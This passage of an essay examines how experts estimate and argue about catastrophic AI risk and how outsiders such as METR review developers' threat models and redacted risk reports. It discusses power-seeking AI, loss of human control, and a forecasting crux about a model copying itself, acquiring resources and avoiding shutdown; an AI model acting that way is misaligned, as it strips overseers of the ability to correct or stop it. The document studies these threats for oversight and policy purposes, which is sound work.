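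The reply about decisions applies to a smaller group of claims. It applies to the total, because anyone who weighs costs against benefits has to take some position on it, at least on whether it is above or below a threshold. It also applies to bottlenecks, because a government that funds DNA order screening instead of monitoring AI use is ranking the two. The reply doesn't show that either position is well founded, and it has no bearing on whether a particular step has a particular probability.

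### How to make the estimates easier to test

Experts who disagree about a catastrophe usually also disagree about whether some earlier event will happen. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance that criminals will use an AI system to run a complete ransomware attack without human help within a year, and another gives 4%. Such an attack would favour the first expert by ten to one, and a year without one would favour the second by 1.6 to one. Before the year starts, both should write down how each outcome would change their estimate of the catastrophe's probability, so that the loser can't decide afterwards that the question was irrelevant.

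Published track records would let outsiders judge the people on a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find out which LEAP panellists were most accurate about AI benchmarks and what else those people believe, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A developer could do something similar for its own threat models by recording each forecast before a new model's tests and then publishing it with the result, including the failures. Experts may not want their names attached to bad scores, but the developer could publish the scores under code names, and outsiders could still see whether the panel forecast more accurately than a trend line.

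The most direct improvement would be to score the individual steps of a risk model. Incident reports and controlled trials can eventually test at least some of the SaferAI panel's answers, such as how often criminals break in, even if nobody can test the combined total for a more advanced AI system. A panel that was badly wrong about break-ins would have a reason to widen its ranges for the untested steps. Even if every step were correct, the total could still be wrong, because the modellers might have combined the steps wrongly or left one out.

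Comparing models with past events is hard. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks caused, so the same estimate can fit one source well and another poorly. They also warn that as criminals use AI in more of their work, it becomes harder to observe what attacks would look like without it. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and giving AI to some of them. Data on attacks from before AI was common are therefore worth collecting now, while the people who investigated those attacks can still say how they were done.

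## Do experts correct one another when they argue about AI risk?

Most of the numbers in an AI risk model can't be checked against outcomes for years, if ever. Until then, the main check on them is other people's objections. A panel that has argued about a number for months seems to deserve more trust than one that has filled in a questionnaire, but only if the argument could have changed the number. Interactive objectivity depends on that condition, and Helen Longino has given the best-known account of what it requires.

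### Longino's four norms

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino argues that researchers need background assumptions to connect data to a hypothesis. A high score on hacking puzzles, for example, is evidence of danger from criminals only if skill at puzzles carries over to real networks. A group can easily miss an assumption that all its members share, however careful they are, and an outsider who does not share it is more likely to notice it. Longino calls criticism *transformative* when it changes what a community believes or how it works. She holds that a community's results are more objective the more room it makes for such criticism.

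She sets out four norms, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). A community needs public *venues* where critics can answer the work they object to. It needs *uptake*, so members must attend to criticism and their views must change over time in response. It needs *shared standards*, so that critics can explain what is wrong in terms the other side has reason to care about. It also needs *equality of intellectual authority*, so that views prevail through argument rather than rank. In the later book she calls this equality "tempered", because people differ in what they know.

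A developer that collects comments by email and never publishes them has not provided a venue in this sense. If a developer publishes every comment and changes nothing, it may be failing at uptake, or the comments may have been poor. Determining which requires reading the comments and the replies.

Longino accepts that a community can meet all four norms and still contain rival theories. Two experts can listen to each other carefully and still give risk estimates of 1% and 10% because they weigh the same evidence differently. Two others can agree because one of them got tired. The distance between final estimates is therefore a poor measure of interactive objectivity, and it is more useful to know what changed the experts' estimates and what could have changed them.

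### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasters a place to argue and a financial incentive to do so, but it made little difference to their largest disagreement, over the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

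Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they did not risk being proved wrong soon. Consistent with the second explanation, participants who were strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

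The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks that today's AI is fairly harmless but that much more capable AI will be deadly should give moderate forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for why experts overestimate how much others agree with them. This overestimate matters because people who believe that most others already agree with them have less reason to look for objections.

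The tournament may also have been a poor test of argument. Some participants complained afterwards that their teams put in little effort, and that they had to discuss dozens of questions when the group disagreed on only a few. A smaller project the next year tried to fix both problems.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters from the tournament, and eleven people concerned about AI, all experts in the field. For eight weeks they read, forecast, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and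 the median concerned participant 31.

They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this question and some related ones.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
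| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The ratio between the groups fell from 250 to about 170, and persuasion explains only part of the drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

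Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in close to the other's own terms, so misunderstanding does not seem to have kept them from agreeing. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said he saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100.

The participants did come away with a much better description of their disagreement. They agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but disagreed about how soon it would be far beyond humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different outlooks. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation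 that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

The two groups nearly agreed over 1,000 years partly because of the longer period and partly because that question counted more outcomes as bad, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. On a separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. Changing the outcome while keeping roughly the same deadline shrinks the ratio from 170 to 32, and the longer period accounts for much of the remaining difference. A threat model that specified both the harm and the date would have prevented some of this argument.

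### What would have changed their minds

Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By Karger's account, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it didn't, consistency would require them to lower it only slightly, to about 0.09%, because the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

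0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

For the pair of participants the researchers used to represent the typical gap, the answer is expected to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question whose answer they would expect to close most of the gap, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. A small expected change is also compatible with an open mind. The sceptics named in advance a finding that would make them ten times as worried, which lets an outsider check for uptake later.

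Shared standards were a bigger problem. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight. Longino's third norm, shared standards, was therefore only partly met, though both sides accepted tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence. Connecting a threat model's disputed steps to such tests would probably help criticism affect the model.

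Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One respondent had learned when each side's intuition held. These scholars could often run new studies to test their ideas, whereas the forecasters of 2023 had to wait to see what happened.

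### Six premises and a very wide range

Arguing about the total probability of disaster can hide where people differ. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report about AI systems that gain power against their designers' intentions. He divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. In a published set of reviews, critics had to give their own probability for each premise. The right-hand column shows how much the total would grow if a reviewer accepted a given premise as certain and changed nothing else.

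| Premise | Carlsmith | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 1.5 times |
| They have strong incentives to do so and to use the systems | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1.5 times |
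| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 2.5 times |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 times |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith's reviewers, who included philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave very different estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the overall probability above 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Most of the other estimates were between 0.4% and 12%.

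A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so Soares must have put every premise above 77%, including the two that Carlsmith put at 40%. Those two multiply to 16% for Carlsmith and at least 77% for Soares, which is at least 4.8 times as much. The other four premises together could raise the total by a factor of 3.1 at most. Soares's total is 15 times Carlsmith's, so the larger part of their disagreement is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether anyone could stop systems that do, and less of it is about how soon capable AI arrives.

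There is no such limit on the low side. Thorstad's total is roughly 250,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. A reviewer could reach it by giving one premise a near-zero probability, or by giving each of the six about an eighth of Carlsmith's figure. An eighth of 40% is 5%, which is not an outlandish estimate for the next fifty years. When the six premises are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each produce a disagreement about the total that looks absurd. Thorstad later argued at length that Carlsmith had given too little support for the idea that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. Opponents can engage with that argument in a way they can't with the figure of 0.00002% alone.

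Similar totals can be just as misleading. Suppose a reviewer is certain that capable AI will arrive and gives a 90% chance that there will be strong incentives to build it, but only a 10% chance that safe systems are much harder to build. The reviewer also gives a 90% chance that humans lose power if things go wrong, and uses Carlsmith's numbers for the other two premises. This reviewer's total is also 5%. The two would appear to agree in a poll that asked only for totals, even though they would fund quite different research.

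Soares objected to the format as well as the figures. He thought that a long chain of premises pulls people towards low totals, partly because they hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who is 99% sure of each of six premises should have a total of 94%, but if modesty leads them to write 90% each time, they get 53%. Criticism of the format is the most useful kind to a modeller, but also the easiest to lose, because a form with boxes for only six probabilities has nowhere to record it.

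Carlsmith published the reviews together with his replies, so the criticism has a public venue and readers can judge his answers. There is less evidence that the criticism changed his views. In May 2022 he added a note that his own estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer persuaded him or AI had advanced faster than he expected.

### A panel of 272

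The largest recent attempt to have experts compare their reasons is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led from MIT. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, though about four fifths of those whose region is known were in Europe or North America. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from unfair discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters for each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

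For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave a catastrophic outcome an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when they assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

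The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In each later round, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but give no figures for how far they moved between rounds. The comments they reprint show that at least some experts changed their minds. One raised the responsibility of governments and regulators to "highly responsible" after further reflection, reasoning that only they can set binding rules. Another raised the rating for AI users to "extremely vulnerable" because they can't control what happens to the data they type in. Others argued back, including one who complained that colleagues were treating people who coax toxic content out of chatbots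 as innocent victims. Another rejected the majority's view that model developers are mainly to blame for security weaknesses, and blamed those who deploy the models.

So the venue worked and there was some uptake, but the paper alone doesn't show how much. Steady ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers, to save the experts time, pre-filled later rounds of the survey with each expert's earlier answers. An expert who had read every objection and rejected it would leave the same record as one who had clicked straight through.

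Criticism had a clearer effect on the survey itself, where specific objections from experts with no control over the study led to two changes. In a pilot with six experts, some objected that the $10 billion threshold for catastrophic financial loss was too low. Some of the risks in question already cause more damage than that every year, and the team raised the threshold to $100 billion. During the main study, experts said they could not sensibly apply a scale of harm to humans to the welfare of AI systems. The researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to infer from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

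The researchers report that experts agreed most at the extremes. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of the agreement at the top of the scale comes from the paper's definition of consensus, which required 90% of experts to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to choose the median itself. On a five-point scale, a median of 5 already means that more than half the experts chose 5, because there is no higher rating, but a median of 3 is possible even when fewer than half chose 3. If 30% choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but there is no consensus because too few experts chose 3.

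### Does discussion only make people conform?

Delphi studies hide the experts' names, but the charts still show everyone what the majority thinks. An expert may move towards that view only because 200 colleagues seem unlikely to be wrong.

The 2023 collaboration provides some evidence that experts' views on AI risk depend on those of their peers. For both sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would have changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg's team think it is probably reasonable to give weight to this, since a change of mind among people whose judgement one trusts suggests that new evidence has appeared. That inference is sound only if the peers are examining the evidence themselves. If they are mostly reacting to one another, the first few to change their minds can shift the whole group.

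Organisers could measure how much experts' written reasons contribute by showing a random half of a panel only the reasons and the other half only the chart of ratings. If the second half moved towards the middle as much as the first, the reasons would have contributed little.

The philosopher John Beatty has described a different danger, in which experts keep disagreeing but the public never finds out. His *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) concerns a panel of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to advise on the effects of radiation, including how large a dose was acceptable. The geneticists disagreed considerably but worried that a divided report would damage their credibility, so they had to weigh describing their differences accurately against the authority of presenting a united view. Experts in that position can each accept a statement as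 the group's view without believing it.

AI risk panels could easily hide disagreement among their experts, because a government or developer that commissions a panel will usually want a single answer. The risk is greater with the SHELF elicitation protocol, which ends in a single distribution, than with IDEA, which keeps the experts' separate estimates.

Averages can also unintentionally hide disagreement. If 80% of a panel put the chance of some catastrophe at 2% and the rest put it at 60%, the average is 13.6%, which none of them believes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the Delphi results, states that "experts judged" 18 of 24 risks to carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper itself, however, describes the figures as panel averages and notes that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic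 outcomes. A minister who reads only the web page would probably think the panel agreed.

Much of the reply to these worries comes from Beatty himself. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), he and Alfred Moore argued that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity damages both their discussions and their honesty about them. On their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a minority that the others can't dismiss improves that quality. The group can still adopt a position, which its members accept as the outcome of a fair discussion, and report who still disagrees and why.

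The forecasting experiments support the reply to some extent. Sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks together and their forecasts remained 170-fold apart, so discussion doesn't force people to agree. But if participants were conforming, they were conforming to their own side. Mixed panels guard against that only if the organisers invite people from more than one camp and the report gives each camp's estimates separately instead of averaging them.

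### A record of the argument

Experts who argued about the total risk from AI hardly changed their minds, whereas one objection from the pilot testers at MIT changed a threshold. Experts can keep a vague total despite almost any argument, because nobody can say how much a given point should change it. An objection to a definition, a missing pathway or a single step identifies something specific to correct. Organisers should therefore ask critics for objections of this kind, and publish the reasons behind every step so that critics can challenge them.

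Panels should also record changes of mind. For each estimate, a panel could publish the expert's number before and after discussion under a code name, with a sentence on what caused any change. It should separate changes caused by arguments from those caused by news or clerical errors, since one sceptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast only by correcting a typing mistake. Experts who don't change their estimates should name the strongest objection they read and say why it failed, so that readers can tell whether they considered the criticism.

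A minority report is worth adding whenever a disagreement would affect the decision. If seven experts on a panel of nine give a step a 50% probability and two give it 10%, the average is 41%. The two should be able to explain in the published report what they know that the others don't, and show that their figure would reduce the total to about a quarter of the headline value. Readers could then see that the result depends on one unresolved question, and might be able to fund research into it.

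Finally, whoever owns the threat model should answer its critics. A public log could list each objection, the deadline for responding, whether the team accepted the objection and why, and what changed in the model. SaferAI's method of inserting false probabilities into a reviewer's list could test whether reviewers notice errors. A critic who has received a reasoned answer should either address it or drop the point, because a team that has to answer the same objection every month will soon stop reading objections.

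## Who can examine and challenge a developer's threat model?

Critics can only challenge a threat model they can read. When a developer decides whether to release an AI model, it relies partly on test results and estimates that nobody outside the company has seen. Effective scrutiny therefore depends largely on which outsiders the company gives access to, what they may publish, and whether they can object early enough to affect the decision.

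### What developers publish and what they keep back

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that two of the four threat models in Anthropic's 186-page report of that month had moved up in severity since the previous report, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. Because Anthropic published its list of threat models, readers could object to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, Mowshowitz thought it odd that the company had left cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

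Developers keep other material private. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although METR saw them. OpenAI describes its tests and safeguards in the system cards that accompany its new models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in these cards "where possible and relevant", so the company judges what is relevant.

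Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strongest for biological threat models, because an account of exactly where novices fail and how AI gets them past that point would help malicious actors. That reason is weaker for the outline of a threat model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop with 22 experts suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to outsiders than its raw numbers, and less sensitive.

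The commercial reason for redaction is harder to assess from outside. If Anthropic revealed how it speeds up its own research, rivals could copy its methods. That would hurt Anthropic, and if rapid progress is dangerous, it could hurt everyone else too. An outsider therefore can't tell whether commercial interest or safety led to a particular redaction.

### The terms of access

In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four groups of assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

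Both arrangements followed a pilot in which METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that spring. The table compares the companies' control over what the reviewers could publish.

| Arrangement | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove or delay? |
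|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | It could not block the report, but it could withdraw without anyone announcing it | Any of its own non-public information |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's February report | Yes | Sensitive information, though METR could say that something was missing |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
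| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | No, the assessors publish independently | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents the lack of a veto as the main news of the October arrangement. This is an improvement on the pilot, because readers then knew that four companies had taken part to the end but could not know whether a fifth had pulled out after seeing where the inquiry was going.

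Formal rights show only part of a company's influence over an assessor. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but METR would presumably have had less reason to hesitate if it didn't need to work with the company again. Similarly, an assessor that has the right to refuse OpenAI's request for a delay may still grant it to preserve the relationship.

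The developer also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic's stated criteria include expertise and independence (an evaluator should hold no equity in the company, for example), but Anthropic decides who meets them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time.

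A reviewer's main power is to publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which has to answer its supervisor, Anthropic can carry on despite METR's objections.

### A survey of sixteen employees

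In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown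 that the risk was very low.

Five employees initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-up could make the result look safer but not more dangerous, because Anthropic did not question the eleven people who had given reassuring answers.

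METR also objected to how Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research. It said AI could speed up research enormously without full automation, for instance by running every experiment while people chose what to study.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of its review on 27 April. One version assessed the report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey, so METR removed two objections from it. Both versions included the objections to the survey's design and to the argument. METR (2026) published the two versions in May and recommended that readers use the first.

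The criticism therefore had a visible effect on a factual error but much less on the reasoning. Anthropic's next report, in August, did address how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic may have been responding to METR, or its models may have improved so much that it could no longer avoid the question.

None of this could have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because the model was already public when METR began its official review on 6 March. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research, evidence that did not exist on the day of the release.

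### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

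The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it hid how close that guess was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could object. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

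METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

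METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a more serious problem. One competent and honest reader might have been enough if the evidence had been decisive, but here a second reader could reasonably reach a different answer. Brinsa notes that METR's own team was not unanimous. Even the part of the estimate based on benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the scores.

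A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called the information highly commercially sensitive but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The members of Parliament who are supposed to examine these developments can therefore read no more of the assessment than the public can.

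### Everyone has an interest

Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR had disclosed both facts.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It depends on donors for money, and METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A mild report helps keep a company cooperative, but an alarming one may appeal to donors who worry about AI. These incentives don't prove that METR's findings are biased, and its candour about the pilot counts in its favour.

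Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Payment at least creates a conflict of interest that is easier to recognise than an unpaid reviewer's need for continued access.

Critics have interests too. A newsletter writer may gain more readers from a flat "no" than from a qualified answer. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, at a time when Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. A rival developer that demanded full disclosure could use what it learned. Such interests are a reason to check an argument carefully. Solaiman's holds up, because without repeatable tests, the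 public can only compare one group's judgement with another's, even when evaluators have access.

### Governments and the international report

Government testers can see more than the public, but they pass little of it on. OpenAI has given British and American government institutes early access to its models, but the public learns of their findings largely through what OpenAI chooses to include in its system cards. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, officials would not disclose how the framework worked, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

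Governments have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Their weapons specialists know which steps in making a weapon are hard, and a detailed test report could reveal those steps. But a government may also want its country's companies to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot tell whether that has affected a judgement they are not allowed to read.

European Union law limits how much a regulator can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is not necessary if a less burdensome one would be at least as effective, and access to sensitive parts of a model counts as a burden. They suggest that a regulator could begin with a cheap, simple test and require more intrusive ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. This protects companies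 from pointless demands, but the regulator must justify each further step, and nobody has yet established how to compare the value of different evaluations.

The International AI Safety Report uses a more open process. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. An interim edition in May 2024 included the differing view of one panel member, who feared its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what people did.

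This independence avoids a problem that participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which they otherwise found appealing as a model. Because the IPCC works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can pressure it. An equivalent body for AI would also face commercial pressure. But the AI report's writers synthesise published evidence, so they can assess the general case for a danger but not the withheld figures behind a company's decision to release a particular model.

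### Competence and diversity

Douglas recognises a tension in interactive objectivity. Participants in a discussion must differ enough to notice one another's assumptions, but also be competent to take part. A stricter standard of competence can leave only people who trained in the same places and read the same things.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities concerned with humanity's long-term future and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions spread the field's ideas and recruited the people who would develop them. This builds a field efficiently, but it selects for people who already find its main arguments persuasive.

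The literature on AI risk modelling has similar overlaps. Five of the proportionality paper's 22 authors also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, and one lists both the European AI Office and METR as affiliations. Another declares a financial interest in Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report and helped pay for the 2022 forecasting tournament. Now called Coefficient Giving, it supports one of the 22 authors. A regulator who consulted all of these works would therefore hear from fewer separate groups than the number of titles suggests, although some collaboration is inevitable in a small field and these authors declared their interests.

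In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the broader case for participation across the whole study of existential risk. They argue that the field relies heavily on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which places great value on advanced technology and very large future populations. Only a small, unrepresentative group holds this outlook, yet it influences which dangers the field studies and which remedies it considers. Cremer and Kemp don't deny that the risks are real, but they want a wider range of methods and more democratic involvement in judging risks that everyone bears.

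In a post about the paper, Cremer described disputes with colleagues over whether to publish it and whether it would put funders off. This is one side's account, but if it is right, even critics inside the field had reason to worry about the consequences of speaking up. Longino's equality of intellectual authority would then be hard to achieve while a few funders support most of the participants.

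The usual reply is that relevant expertise is scarce, as SaferAI found when it recruited its panel. A large assembly could not read secret material and would spend much of its time learning the basics. Participants in Jackson's workshop expected that a broad process might gain legitimacy but make agreement harder and give interest groups more openings, while a small specialist body might work better but struggle to win trust.

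The scarcity of expertise is a strong argument against asking the general public to estimate the success rate of a network intrusion, but a weaker one against widening the range of experts. METR's most damaging objections to Anthropic's survey concerned the answer options, the leading wording and the selective follow-up. A specialist in survey design could have raised all of them without knowing anything about language models. A more diverse team would also have been more competent to review Anthropic's claim that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. METR said it had not looked deeply into that claim because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

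Cremer and Kemp's case for wider participation is stronger for a threat model's list of pathways than for its estimates of technical steps. People who run hospitals or water systems may notice pathways and consequences that AI researchers miss, but it is less clear that wider participation would improve the estimate of a technical step.

### Better standing for critics

The most direct reform would be to stop developers from choosing their own reviewers. A regulator could keep a pool of qualified groups, fund them through a levy on all large developers, and assign one to each risk report at random. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the ideas that need research, and their workshop participants agreed that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. The pool would be small at first, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even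 if the pool had only three groups, a developer could not pick the most sympathetic one, and a group that wrote a harsh report would not lose its next assignment.

Tiered disclosure would let more people check the evidence without the developer having to publish all of it. For a biological threat model, the public could see the steps, which of them the developer thinks AI helps with, and the overall rating. Approved reviewers would also see the estimates and the reasons for them, and a few specialists would see the laboratory details. Outsiders can keep secrets of this kind. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they refer to them by code name.

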